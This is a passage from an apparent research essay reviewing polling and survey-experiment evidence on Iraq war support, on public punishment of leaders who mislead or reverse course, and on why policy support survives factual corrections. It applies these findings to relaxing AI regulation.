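Support kept falling. Pew asked whether using force was the right decision, and the share saying yes first fell below half in October 2004, to 46 per cent. Gallup asked whether sending troops was a mistake. Shortly after the war's first anniversary 42 per cent said yes, and by June 2004 a majority did. Opinion recovered somewhat that September, in the middle of the presidential campaign, though still no weapons had been found. Roll Call's *Record High Number of Americans Call Iraq War a Mistake* (2008) reports that 63 per cent called the war a mistake in April 2008, more than the 61 per cent who said so of Vietnam in May 1971.

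### Belief and support side by side

People who held more false beliefs about the war were more likely to support it. Kull and colleagues examined three beliefs that were plainly untrue in the summer of 2003: that the United States had found weapons, that it had found clear evidence of Saddam working closely with al-Qaeda, and that most people in the world favoured the war. Support for the decision to go to war was 23 per cent among people who held none of these beliefs, 53 per cent among those who held one, 78 per cent among those who held two and 86 per cent among those who held all three. After adjustment for age, sex, income, education, party, voting intention and news habits, holding at least one of the beliefs was associated with 4.3 times the odds of supporting the war, while intending to vote for Bush was associated with 3 times the odds.

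That does not show that the beliefs produced the support. Someone who already favours a war has a motive to think it has been vindicated, and the researchers measured beliefs and support at the same time. *Who Really Thinks Saddam Was Personally Involved?* (Becker, McCutcheon and Vlad, 2006) provides some evidence that support can produce belief. In one series of polls, the belief that Saddam took part in the 11 September attacks rose after the invasion and then began to fall. It had not built up in the months before, when the administration was making its case for war. Becker and colleagues suggest that the war may have encouraged people to look for a justification.

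The figures below come from polls that asked different questions, so only rows with the same wording can be compared directly.

| When | Belief about the weapons | Support for the war | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 | 56% certain that Iraq has biological or chemical weapons | 63% favour an invasion with ground troops | Gallup; AEI |
| Late March 2003 | 84% confident that the US will find weapons | 68% say Iraq is worth a war | Moore |
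| May 2003 | 34% think the US has found weapons | 68% say war was the right decision | Kull and colleagues |
| June 2003 | 43% certain that Iraq had biological or chemical weapons; 53% confident that the US will find weapons | 56% say Iraq was worth a war | Gallup; Moore |
| September to November 2003 | 24% think the US has found weapons (September) | 57% say war was the right decision (November) | Kull and colleagues |
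| March to June 2006 | 18% think the US has found weapons (March) | 46% say sending troops was not a mistake (June) | Becker and colleagues; Gallup |

Between May and September 2003, the share of people who falsely believed that the United States had found weapons fell by ten points. In polls that summer, 73 per cent of those who believed this thought that going to war had been the best decision, against 41 per cent of those who did not. If the belief caused that whole 32-point gap, its loss would have lowered support for the war by about three points (ten per cent of 32). Support actually fell by eleven points between May and November. This rough estimate leaves out people who never thought weapons had been found but had expected them to be, and the failure to find any may have changed their views too.

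The estimate from people's own explanations is higher. Moore reported that 42 per cent of adults no longer thought, or had never thought, that Iraq was worth a war. Of these, 24 per cent gave false claims or missing weapons as a reason, which is about a tenth of all adults. Opposition had risen by 19 points since April, so the weapons could account for at most about half of the rise, even if all of these people had changed sides since then. Just as many opponents said that the war had resolved nothing or had wasted lives.

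Only 8 per cent of supporters mentioned stopping the weapons. Supporters talked instead about protecting the country, removing Saddam and freeing the Iraqi people. In January 2002, 77 per cent of the public had said that proof of Iraq developing such weapons would be a very important reason to use force. Some of the difference comes from the question format, because people agree to listed reasons that they would not think of unprompted. But someone who had supported the war because of the weapons could also have become an opponent by June or found another reason to support it. The poll can't distinguish these people from those who never cared about the weapons.

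After 2003, support for the war no longer tracked belief in the weapons. The share of Americans who thought the United States had found weapons stayed at about a fifth between the summer of 2003 and 2006. In a Harris poll, the share who believed Iraq had possessed them rose 14 points between February 2005 and July 2006, after two Republican senators publicised an intelligence report that others soon contradicted. Meanwhile, Gallup found that the average share calling the war a mistake grew every year. A loss of belief in the weapons therefore cannot explain why support kept falling while that belief was recovering.

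### What else was happening

The search for weapons failed in the same months that the occupation began to go badly. Bush announced the end of major combat on 1 May 2003. In the first weeks of the war, more than 90 per cent of Americans thought the military effort was going well, but by late summer, as an insurgency grew, about 60 per cent did. By October, 56 per cent of Democrats wanted the troops home as soon as possible, up 12 points from September.

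In March 2004 attackers killed four American security contractors and desecrated their bodies. Photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib followed, and in May fewer than half of Americans thought the war was going even fairly well. In June, between Kay's testimony and Duelfer's report, Gallup first found a majority who called the war a mistake. By the end of the war more than 4,000 American service members had died. Any of these events could have turned people against the war, and the polls cannot separate their effects because everyone lived through all of them in the same order.

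### Success, party and interpretation

In *Iraq the Vote*, the political scientists Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler distinguish people's expectations of whether the United States will succeed from their judgement of whether going to war was right. Expectations of success best predict how many casualties people will tolerate, while the judgement about going to war best predicts how they voted in the 2004 presidential election. On this account, the failure to find weapons should have damaged belief that the war was right more directly than expectations of success. People could conclude that the invasion had been wrong and still want to see it through.

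Events in 2007 allow a partial test of this distinction. Bush sent more than 20,000 extra troops, violence fell, and the share of Americans who said the war was going well rose from 30 per cent in February 2007 to 48 per cent a year later. Support for keeping troops in Iraq also rose, but only from 43 to 47 per cent. Yet the share who thought the original decision was right fell from 43 to 38 per cent, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward the War in Iraq* (2008). This fits the distinction, and it means that expected success cannot fully explain why people came to regret the war.

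The three had argued earlier that the public can accept mounting losses unless events convince it that success is impossible. A critic replied that this argument combines two theses. *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War* (Reifler and Gelpi, 2006) contains the exchange.

Berinsky (2007) argues in *Assuming the costs of war* that battlefield events matter much less. He compared surveys from the Second World War and from Iraq and found little sign that people weigh costs against benefits. He argues that people instead take their position from political leaders they trust, so opinion divides when the leaders divide. The best evidence for this is that the gap between the parties widened even though their supporters had seen the same casualties and the same failed search for weapons. In February 2003, 83 per cent of Republicans and 52 per cent of Democrats, counting independents who leaned to either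 party, told Pew that they favoured military action. By early 2008, 70 per cent of Republicans and 14 per cent of Democrats thought the war had been the right decision (Pew Research Center, 2008).

This view has difficulties too. Before the invasion, 40 per cent of Democrats opposed it, though few Democratic leaders did so openly. Only 12 of the 35 front-page *New York Times* stories that Gershkoff and Kushner examined quoted a Democrat. *Partisan Identity and Foreign Policy*, a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, cites an argument by the researchers Hayes and Guardino that some Democrats and independents followed foreign leaders, whose opposition the American press reported widely. Counting foreign leaders makes the theory fit the evidence, but it also makes the theory harder to test. Republican support fell as well, though more slowly. Smeltz notes that by 2014 only 40 per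 cent of Republicans thought the war had been worth fighting.

Leaders may also lose some of their influence over public opinion as a war goes on and people learn more about it, as *Reality Asserts Itself* (Baum and Groeling, 2010) argues.

A third account comes from *Same facts, different interpretations* (Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues, 2007), which questioned the same people repeatedly as conditions in Iraq changed. Most of them, whatever their party, held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts. They differed over what the facts meant, and these interpretations shaped their opinions of how the government was handling the war more than their beliefs did. This only partly conflicts with the widespread false beliefs that Kull and colleagues found, because about three quarters of the people in their polls also knew that the United States had found no weapons.

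In June 2003, 73 per cent of respondents in one sample knew that no weapons had been found, and 86 per cent in another thought it at least likely that Iraq had possessed biological or chemical weapons before the war. If the two samples are comparable, at least 59 per cent must have held both views, since the figures add up to 159. These people accepted that nothing had been found without concluding that the weapons had never existed. They could reasonably do so in the third month of a search, because the weapons might have been hidden or moved.

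The three accounts overlap. Party leaders offer interpretations of the failed search, and how people interpret it can affect whether they still think the war can be won. Of the three, the party account best explains who changed sides and is weakest at explaining why support fell in every group.

### Korea, Afghanistan and Britain

A majority can come to regret a war even when the claim used to justify it was true. In February and March 1952, most Americans told Gallup that sending troops to Korea had been a mistake, although North Korea had invaded the South.

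Afghanistan is a closer comparison, because it involved the same president and started at a similar level of support. In October 2001, 80 per cent approved of sending troops there. The justification for that war, that al-Qaeda operated from Afghanistan, was true. In the summer of 2007, only 25 per cent called the Afghan war a mistake, compared with 56 per cent who had said the same of Iraq that February (Gallup). One would expect a gap like this if a false justification reduces support for a war, but far fewer Americans had died in Afghanistan by then, and allied governments had backed that war from the start. Opinion on Afghanistan also declined in later years, so the true justification may have delayed disillusion but did not prevent it.

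The British government said in a dossier of September 2002 that Iraq could have some of its weapons ready within 45 minutes. Polls cited by Kull and colleagues suggest that British support for the war surged, as American support did. In January 2003 Gallup International asked people in 38 countries whether they favoured military action by America and its allies alone, and no country had a majority in favour. In April and May, with British troops in Iraq, a majority of Britons approved of their country's decision to take part. In Spain, which also contributed troops, a majority was opposed. The weapons claim alone therefore cannot explain why British support rose.

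Polls taken in 2003 are the best measure of British and American opinion that year. People who have since turned against a war may forget that they backed it, so a later survey asking about their past views could understate how much support the failed claim once had.

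## Do people punish leaders whose case for military force was false?

In survey experiments, people withdraw support from a president who justified military force with false or misleading claims, even when the operation succeeds or the president made an honest mistake. The Iraq polls could not isolate this effect because too much else went wrong at the same time, whereas experimenters can keep the war the same for everyone and change only what the president said about it. The penalty may not be as large in ordinary politics, where rivals dispute what happened and many people never hear of it.

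### Lies, selective emphasis and mistakes

Maxey (2021), in *Limited Spin*, tried to resolve a dispute among scholars. Some expected the public to defer to presidents on national security, which would leave presidents free to mislead, while others expected lies to come out and to hurt a president more than they had helped. Both sides relied on historical evidence about how leaders made decisions, which shows little about how the public reacts.

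Maxey separated two kinds of misinformation, deceit, which is outright lying, and spin, which is stressing some facts and playing down others so that fewer people object. Suppose intelligence analysts disagree about whether an enemy has chemical weapons. A president who says they all agree is lying, while one who describes the suspicious factories but never mentions the doubters is spinning. Maxey also examined how people treat mistakes, such as when a president trusts a report that turns out to be wrong.

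Maxey ran three experiments on whether people penalise presidents for misinformation. The first also compared the effects of spin and deceit. The second tested whether the penalty depends on the kind of threat, the president's perceived intentions and the outcome of the operation, and the third added party loyalty. Support for the president's policies fell once people learned of the misinformation, even when it was only spin. A successful operation reduced the loss but did not remove it. If that holds outside the experiments, George W. Bush would have lost some support over the missing weapons even if the occupation of Iraq had gone smoothly.

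People also punished presidents as severely for mistakes as for lies. This makes more sense if the question is whether to support the policy, because someone who backed a war because of weapons that turn out not to exist loses that reason whether the president invented the weapons or believed a bad report. The same person might still think much worse of the liar. Good faith may therefore protect the reputation of someone whose sincere warning proves false, but not support for the policy they recommended.

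Yarhi-Milo and Ribar (2023), in *Who Punishes Leaders for Lying About the Use of Force?*, argued that voters judge leaders by the standards they apply to friends and colleagues. They measured the personality traits of Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate and deceive, and self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting how one presents oneself to suit the audience. Most people were willing to punish a president who lied, but those who scored high on either trait were far less willing, and some did not punish the president at all. The study randomly assigned the president's behaviour but not respondents' personalities, so people with these traits may differ from others in other ways that affect their answers. Still, the result fits Yarhi-Milo and Ribar's explanation better than the idea that voters forgive lies only out of party loyalty.

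### The price of backing down

Leaders can also lose support at home by threatening another country and then not carrying out the threat. This loss is called an audience cost, an idea the political scientist James Fearon developed in 1994. The risk of it can help a leader abroad, because an opponent is more likely to believe a threat if backing down would embarrass the leader who made it. A leader who backs down has not necessarily said anything false about the world. But a government that relaxes a restriction resembles that leader, because it told the public the rule was necessary and now acts as though it is not.

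Historical cases are a poor guide to the size of audience costs, the public penalties leaders face for backing down from a threat. Leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid making the threat, so the heaviest penalties rarely appear. Michael Tomz got around this problem in 2007 with an experiment about an invented crisis, in which backing down lowered the president's approval by 16 percentage points. *Backing Out or Backing In?*, by Levy, McKoy and colleagues, reused Tomz's scenario in the summer of 2014 and extended it to presidents who promise to stay out of a war and then join it.

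The experiment randomly assigned 2,226 Americans, recruited online, to six groups. Everyone read that a foreign country had invaded its neighbour. The president either said that the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president either sent troops or did not. Two groups also read that the president had received new information that supported the change of course, and that military experts agreed with it. The table shows how many people in each group approved of the president's handling of the crisis. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points either way.

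| President's first statement | What the president did | Reason for the change | Approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | No change | 51% |
| Will send troops | Stayed out | None given | 29% |
| Will send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |
| Will send troops | Sent troops | No change | 53% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | None given | 41% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |

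Without an explanation, a president who backed out of a threat did 22 points worse than one who never made it. A president who joined the war after promising to stay out did 12 points worse than one who threatened force from the start. Backing out raised the share of people who called the president incompetent by more than 30 points, while joining the war raised it by only 8. Both kinds of reversal made people much more likely to think other countries would doubt future American promises.

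New information removed the penalty for backing out. Approval rose from 29 to 65 per cent, 14 points higher than for the president who had never made a threat. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested the same idea in 2012. In their experiment, 39 per cent approved of a president who backed down because of new information and 33 per cent approved of one who never became involved, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The explanation removed the penalty in both experiments, but the evidence that voters reward the retreat is much weaker.

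In both experiments, the explanation combined new intelligence with the agreement of military experts. Levy and colleagues tested the two separately in a later survey. Each reduced the penalty, and intelligence worked slightly better. They also asked people who had read no explanation whether they thought the president had learned something new. People were 8 points more likely to assume so when the president had joined a war than when the president had backed out of one, so a leader who retreats without giving a reason seems to get less benefit of the doubt.

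This forgiveness is hard to reconcile with Maxey's finding that people punish mistakes as severely as lies. Timing may explain the difference. The president who backed out learned the truth before sending any troops, whereas Maxey's presidents had already used force. If so, people forgive a correction more easily when it comes before the damage. A government that relaxes a rule would fall between these two cases, because it corrects its course after companies and consumers have paid for the rule.

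### Would voters forgive a government for relaxing a rule?

Domestic politics is a closer comparison than an invented invasion. Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, doubted that results about presidents and foreign crises would apply to other issues, where the public gives presidents less leeway. He ran two experiments in the United States. In the first, 1,550 adults read about an unnamed candidate's position on an immigration bill. In the second, 1,078 people read about a member of Congress and a bill on patents.

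Ratings of politicians who switched sides without explanation fell by 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average). If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.40 would move a politician from the middle of a field of 100 to about 34th from the bottom. The member of Congress who cited new information recovered almost all of the loss, and one who appealed to personal conscience recovered more than half. In the first experiment, an appeal to fairness halved the loss, but weighing the bill's good and bad effects did little to reduce it.

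The new-information explanation worked even though readers thought political motives had mattered more than policy ones. They seem to have accepted the reason without forming a better opinion of the politician's motives. But Robison gave them only the politician's own account, whereas opponents of a government that relaxed a rule would say the industry had bought it off.

German voters were less forgiving in late 2022. Researchers showed them invented parties that had reversed their positions on vaccinating children against Covid-19 and on closing nuclear power stations. On vaccination, people rated themselves about half a point less likely, on a seven-point scale, to vote for a party that had switched. The penalty was similar whether the party cited new scientific evidence or wanted a place in government. On nuclear power, they tolerated a switch made because of a crisis. On both issues,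 a party gained support from voters when it moved towards their position, whatever its reason.

Other evidence suggests the direction of the change matters. In *Trade Rage*, a survey experiment about an American president who threatens to raise tariffs, people disapproved of the threat but generally supported backing down from it. LSE's *While the public punishes politicians who flip-flop, criticism from the media may* (2022) reports that voters don't punish politicians for switching to the policy voters prefer, and are more forgiving when an issue is new and uncertain.

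AI is a new and uncertain issue, which should help a government that changes its mind. But most Americans want AI restricted, so a government that relaxed a popular rule would be moving away from them. To keep their support, it might need evidence that persuades people to want a looser rule, as well as evidence that justifies its change of mind. Robison found only limited signs that a politician's reasons for switching change people's own views. When the candidate switched to supporting the immigration bill and cited fairness, support for the bill rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale, mostly among liberals. The same appeal changed little when the candidate switched to opposing the bill.

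So a government is best placed to relax an AI rule when voters had no firm view of the rule, the government explains the new evidence, and independent experts confirm that evidence. Someone who wanted the rule because of a particular danger might accept good evidence that the danger had shrunk, but someone who wanted it on principle would have no reason to change their mind and might see the explanation as an excuse.

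### From the experiments to real politics

Experimenters usually ask about an invented leader described in a few sentences, but people already have opinions about a real president. *The Reputational Penalty* reports three studies in which fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate and worsened their opinion of politicians who had spread misinformation, but only if the politician was not well known. The fact-checks did not change attitudes to policy, whereas Maxey found that exposure lowered support for the president's policies. The difference may arise because support for a war depends on the president's word more than support for most policies does.

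People do sometimes punish well-known presidents, though. For *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf ran an experiment during the transition after the 2016 election, varying whether the leader who backed down from a threat was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. Trump and Obama could each reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats accepted that explanation from Trump.

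A few months later, Trump ordered a missile strike on a Syrian airfield after a chemical attack on civilians, although he had repeatedly promised to stay out of the conflict. The 2014 experiment suggested that a reversal of this kind would lower his approval by about 12 points. Poast, McKoy and colleagues, who had run that experiment, wrote within days that there was little visible drop in his standing (*When presidents ‘back in’ to foreign conflicts, here’s what happens*, 2017). This doesn't refute their findings, because the administration had cited new intelligence, which removed most of the penalty in their experiment. It doesn't confirm them either, because some news outlets praised the strike and Trump's approval was already low, so he had fewer supporters to lose.

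The experiments are also limited because they measure only immediate reactions, and Maxey describes the costs as short-term. According to LSE, voters judge a recent change of position more harshly than one from many years ago. A leader who waits may therefore lose less than the experiments suggest. Regret about the Iraq war grew over time, but new casualties and setbacks kept the original decision in the news.

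Everyone in an experiment learns what the president did, but in real life some people never hear about it, and a false claim may never be exposed. If a third of the public heard about a retreat and judged it as harshly as the 2014 respondents did, while everyone else's opinion stayed the same, the 22-point penalty would shrink to about 7 points overall. A false accusation can also hurt a politician, even after it has been corrected. In Robison's second experiment, some people read that a member of Congress had been accused of switching sides and that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had found the accusation untrue. They still rated the politician 0.28 of a standard deviation lower than other participants rated a politician whose record wasn't mentioned.

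Experiments disagree about how much party loyalty limits punishment. Evers and colleagues found that supporters of both parties punished an empty threat equally. In Maxey's third experiment, on misinformation, Republican leaders who mainly needed to satisfy their own base had the most freedom to mislead. *When Do Broken Campaign Promises Matter?* (2025) found in four experiments that people play down promises broken by leaders on their own side, but not those broken by the other side. The results could differ because it is easy to see whether a president carried out a threat to use force, while supporters can usually find a way to defend a misleading statement or a half-kept promise. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

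Kim (2024) reports in *When facts don't matter* that voters often know when their own party's claims lack evidence, but still respond well to them if they think the claims point to something deeper. These voters would learn nothing new if such a claim were exposed.

The effect of public disapproval depends largely on who disapproves. Maxey (2025) argues in *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* that polarisation has made it harder to hold leaders to account than it was in the early 2000s, because politicians now gain more from pleasing their base than from building a broad coalition. On this view, even majority opposition does a president little political harm if it does not include members of the president's own party. An average drop in approval can therefore be misleading. A ten-point loss among voters who would never have backed the president changes nothing at the next election,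 while a smaller loss within the president's party could lose them the nomination.

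## Why can a claim be corrected while support for the policy survives?

Support for a policy can survive the correction of a claim used to justify it because most people's support doesn't depend on that claim alone. Someone who has had a view on immigration for twenty years, for example, has other reasons for it. In survey experiments on real political issues, people who read a correction usually accept it, but then give nearly the same answers about the policy or the politician as people who never read it. In experiments about an invented military operation, support drops when the president's claim is shown to be false, because that claim is almost the only thing participants know about the operation.

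### Do people accept corrections?

For some years, the best-known evidence suggested that corrections often failed to change people's beliefs. In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler (2010, *When Corrections Fail*) gave 130 students at an American university a mock news article in which George W. Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, also read that the official search had found no stockpiles and no active weapons programme. All the students then said whether they agreed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion but hid or destroyed them.

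Among conservatives, agreement was 32 per cent without the correction and 64 per cent with it. Among everyone else, agreement fell from 22 to 13 per cent. Nyhan and Reifler called the rise among conservatives a backfire effect. They suggested that people who argue hard against unwelcome information can end up with more reasons for their original view than they started with.

Only 33 of the students were conservatives. If about half of them read each version, the 32-point gap comes to roughly five people. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a simpler version in spring 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. Correcting Bush's claim that his tax cuts had raised government revenue did backfire, and agreement among 60 conservatives rose from 36 to 67 per cent. Correcting the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on conservatives and centrists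 but not on liberals.

Wood and Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. The experiments reused the original article on Iraqi weapons. No correction backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85 per cent of issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives.

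A later replication reached the same conclusion during the heated last two months of the 2020 American election campaign. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports eight experiments with 17,681 people, using 21 false claims then in circulation and PolitiFact's fact-checks of them. Reading a false claim raised belief in it by 4.3 points on a 100-point scale. Reading the fact-check as well lowered belief by 10.5 points, to below the level of people who had seen neither. About two thirds of that reduction remained after a week and half after more than two weeks.

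Backfire is therefore a poor explanation of why support for a policy survives after its justification is corrected. Most people who read a correction come to hold more accurate beliefs, though the effect may fade. Outside experiments, many people never read the correction.

### Do their opinions follow?

*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood, 2020) reports a study of the 2016 presidential election. In one experiment, participants read an article about Donald Trump's convention speech, which had described rising crime. Some versions added FBI figures showing that violent crime had fallen substantially since 1991. In one of the two samples, Trump supporters who read only his claim scored 4.17 on a five-point scale, where higher scores mean a stronger belief that crime had risen. Those who also read the figures scored 3.31. When the article also quoted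 Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures and attacking the FBI, the score was 3.65, still well below 4.17. None of the versions detectably changed Trump supporters' opinion of him.

In the other experiment, researchers asked people to watch the first presidential debate, then showed some of them a fact-check of Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Trump supporters who saw it corrected their beliefs about unemployment there. Five days later they were less likely to say he had won the debate, but no less likely to say they would vote for him. Coppock and colleagues found the same thing in 2020. False claims and fact-checks each moved people's feelings about the politicians and groups concerned by less than half a point out of 100.

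These results concern politicians. One wrong statistic is a weak reason to abandon a candidate, so a voter who accepts the correction and votes the same way is not necessarily reasoning badly. Correcting a claim should affect support for a policy more, because the claim bears directly on the policy.

Researchers have tested this most often on immigration. Americans greatly overestimate the share of immigrants in the population, and those who overestimate most tend to like immigration least. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven experiments over eleven years that told randomly chosen people the true figure, about 12 in 100 for most of that time. Sides explained the results on the politics site Good Authority. In one experiment, estimates dropped by six points among people who saw the figure and by eleven among those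 whose own guess the researchers explicitly corrected. Their views on whether to raise or lower immigration did not consistently change.

In a 2016 version of the paper, the correction did not affect views consistently. On a five-point scale where higher numbers mean wanting less immigration, it raised the average from 3.51 to 3.74 in 2006 but seemed to lower it from 3.83 to 3.53 in 2008. Either result alone could have supported a confident conclusion about corrections. When Hopkins and colleagues combined two further experiments from 2010, the effect was 0.10, small enough to be due to chance, and people who had guessed highest reacted no differently from the rest.

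The number of immigrants may not be anyone's reason for opposing immigration. Sides suspects that people form their attitude on other grounds and then guess a number that fits it. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2024) chose a fact closer to a common complaint, the use of welfare. In January 2022 they told 962 Americans that 8.6 per cent of white Americans received food stamps, and asked them to guess the share among Mexican immigrants. They then told about half of them, chosen at random, that the true figure was 15.15 per cent. Those who had guessed too high lowered their estimates, but became no more willing to increase immigration or to fund food stamps.

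This correction left the complaint partly intact, though. The true figure is still almost twice that for white Americans, so people who objected to the difference learned only that it was smaller than they had thought. A warning about AI could also prove partly wrong, if the danger turned out to be real but less likely than the warning's sponsors had said.

### Several independent reasons

The simplest explanation is that only some supporters rely on the claim, and only some of those change their minds when it is corrected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 78 per cent of the public supports a restriction, 30 per cent of those supporters rely only on a claim that evidence then discredits, and 40 per cent of that group accept the correction and change their minds. Support falls by 0.78 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.0936, or about 9.4 percentage points, to 68.6 per cent.

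If *S* is the original support, *r* the share of supporters who rely only on the claim, and *m* the share of those supporters who change their minds, the new level of support is *S*(1 − *rm*). The table keeps *S* at the invented 78 per cent and varies *r* and *m*.

| Supporters who rely only on the claim | Support if 40% of them change their minds | Support if 80% of them change their minds |
|---|---|---|
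| 10% | 74.9% | 71.8% |
| 30% | 68.6% | 59.3% |
| 60% | 59.3% | 40.6% |
| 90% | 49.9% | 21.8% |

If 40 per cent of the supporters who rely only on the discredited claim change their minds, the restriction keeps its majority until about 90 per cent of all supporters rely only on that claim. If 80 per cent change their minds, it loses its majority once more than 45 per cent of all supporters rely only on that claim.

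Polls rarely measure *r*. They ask which reasons people find convincing, but a popular reason may not be anyone's only reason. Suppose that every supporter believes the claim, and that half also hold a second reason and half hold a third. If the second and third reasons are statistically independent, a quarter of supporters have neither and rely on the claim alone (0.5 × 0.5). If the two always go together, half of supporters rely on the claim alone. So the number of reasons matters less than how often the same people hold them.

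The calculation also assumes that losing one reason leaves the others unaffected, which is doubtful when people learned several reasons from the same source. Many Americans worry about both the misuse of AI and AI acting on its own. If they heard both warnings from the same scientists and one was discredited, they might believe the other less.

Someone who supports a policy for several reasons may keep supporting it after losing one of them, but not after losing them all. Experiments that give people more than one fact fit this model. *Does information change attitudes toward immigrants?*, by Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal, reports promising results from a comprehensive package of information, whereas correcting a single number had done little. Sides also notes that a package covering immigrants' numbers and their economic and linguistic assimilation increased support for immigration.

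### Reasons adopted after the choice

Some people settle on a policy first and find the reason later. *There Must Be a Reason* (Prasad, Perrin and colleagues, 2009) studied this among voters in the 2004 American election. The researchers posted a survey to about 1,000 voters in heavily Republican precincts. Of the 246 who sent usable replies, 73 per cent said that Saddam Hussein had been responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001 or had given substantial help. The researchers then interviewed 49 Bush voters who held this belief and challenged it with two newspaper cuttings. One reported that the official commission had found no link. In the other, Bush denied that his administration had ever said Saddam and al-Qaeda arranged the attacks together. The researchers used Bush's denial because these voters would trust him.

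Some interviewees denied ever having believed in the link. One, shown his own survey answer, said he had made a mistake. Others resisted the information, and some treated the war itself as evidence, reasoning that a government would not do something so drastic without cause, so there had to be a connection. Prasad and colleagues call this inferred justification. If they are right, the belief came from support for the war, so correcting it gives people no reason to withdraw that support.

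The University at Buffalo's *Study Demonstrates How We Support Our False Beliefs* (2009) concludes that belief in a link between Iraq and terrorism did not come from pro-Bush propaganda. Interviews with 49 volunteers from Republican areas cannot establish that. They show that inferred justification happens, but not how common it is, and Bush's speeches had mentioned Iraq and terrorism together for months before the war gave anyone a reason to infer a link. Still, one series of polls found that the belief became more common after the invasion, which fits the study's account. A regulation might prompt the same inference if people assume that governments license only dangerous things, but this is an analogy, not a finding.

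People may also replace a reason that has failed. Rovelo and colleagues tested two ways this could happen, one being that someone who learns that fewer immigrants use welfare than claimed starts to worry more about culture. They found no sign of this, as concern about the cultural impact of immigration was the same whether or not people had read the correction. The result favours the arithmetic explanation, in which people already had the other reasons and these did not need to grow stronger.

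The other way to keep supporting a policy is to lower the number one considers acceptable, so that even the true number seems too high. Participants said what share of Mexican immigrants should be allowed to receive food stamps. Among everyone who had overestimated, the correction lowered that share by 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. Among the half who had overestimated most, it lowered the share by 9.8 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But the researchers had not planned that split in advance, and they warn against strong conclusions. They still call the evidence "suggestive" in a new version of the paper from June 2026. The drop also has a possible innocent explanation. Someone who thought 40 per cent received food stamps, and saw nothing wrong with that, may simply have lowered their answer to match the new number.

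Continuing to support a policy after the claimed risk is corrected can also be rational. A person who supported an AI restriction because of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe might learn that the chance is 1 per cent and decide that this is still too high. They would be right if the loss would be a thousand times the cost of the restriction. Their support is suspicious if they would have kept the same view whatever the number.

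### Impressions that outlast the correction

A false claim can still affect people's attitudes after they stop believing it. *Belief Echoes* (Thorson 2016) found this in three experiments with negative political information, even when the correction came immediately. In one of them, described in *Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler 2018), one group read an article containing a false claim about a candidate, followed by a correction. Another group read the article without the correction, and the rest saw neither the claim nor the correction. The correction completely removed belief in the claim, but people who had read both still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the claim.

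Thorson's results suggest that a corrected claim can still affect attitudes, either automatically or through deliberate thought. In the deliberate case, someone who reads a corrected accusation against a candidate might decide that nobody would have made it if the candidate were beyond reproach.

It is less clear how large these echoes are outside Thorson's experiments. In the 2020 replication, which Thorson also worked on, false claims barely changed people's feelings. But that study used people and groups already in the news, and most participants probably already had opinions about them. Fact-checks likewise seem to hurt only politicians who are not well known. If unfamiliar things are more open to a lingering impression, a false story about a new AI system could leave people warier of AI long after they stopped believing it. That wariness would help sustain support for a restriction,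 but not for a policy sold on a false promise of benefits, because the echoes Thorson measured were negative.

### Partisan motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is thinking aimed at a conclusion the person already wants. It is partisan when that conclusion suits their party. It has limits, because people still need a justification that seems reasonable to them. A loyal party supporter who meets an unwelcome fact can reject it, distrust whoever reported it, explain it away or treat it as unimportant.

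Backfire, the most extreme form of rejection, is rare. Distrust is easier to find. In the 2016 crime experiment, Trump supporters who read the FBI figures rated the article as less accurate and less fair than did those who read only Trump's claim. In one sample, they also rated federal crime statistics as less accurate. Yet they had shifted their own beliefs towards those statistics. The researchers found no evidence that Trump supporters explained the fall in crime in a way that suited them, such as by crediting tougher policing. By contrast, Gaines and colleagues had found that the parties interpreted the same facts about Iraq differently.

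In the 2020 experiments, Democrats moved further than Republicans when a fact-check contradicted a claim that flattered their own side, which partisan motivated reasoning does not predict. Coppock and colleagues suggest that Democrats may trust PolitiFact more, and that Republicans may have seen the claims that suited them so often that those beliefs were harder to change.

Party leaders can also change what a loyal supporter needs to defend. In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler's correction about Iraqi weapons worked on conservatives. By then the Bush administration had distanced itself from the weapons as a reason for the war, and the researchers suggest that conservatives may have done the same. The correlation between believing in the weapons and thinking the invasion right was 0.54 among conservatives who read no correction and 0.10 among those who read it. This is consistent with support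 for the war no longer depending on belief in the weapons. However, the sample had only about 60 conservatives, and a change in the question's wording might also explain why the correction worked. The eight conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem did not accept the correction.

Party loyalty matters less in opinions about AI regulation. Large majorities in both parties prefer mandatory standards to no regulation, so neither party's supporters have much of a partisan position to defend. That could change if one party took up the cause of AI companies, and then supporters of each party might interpret the same failed prediction differently.

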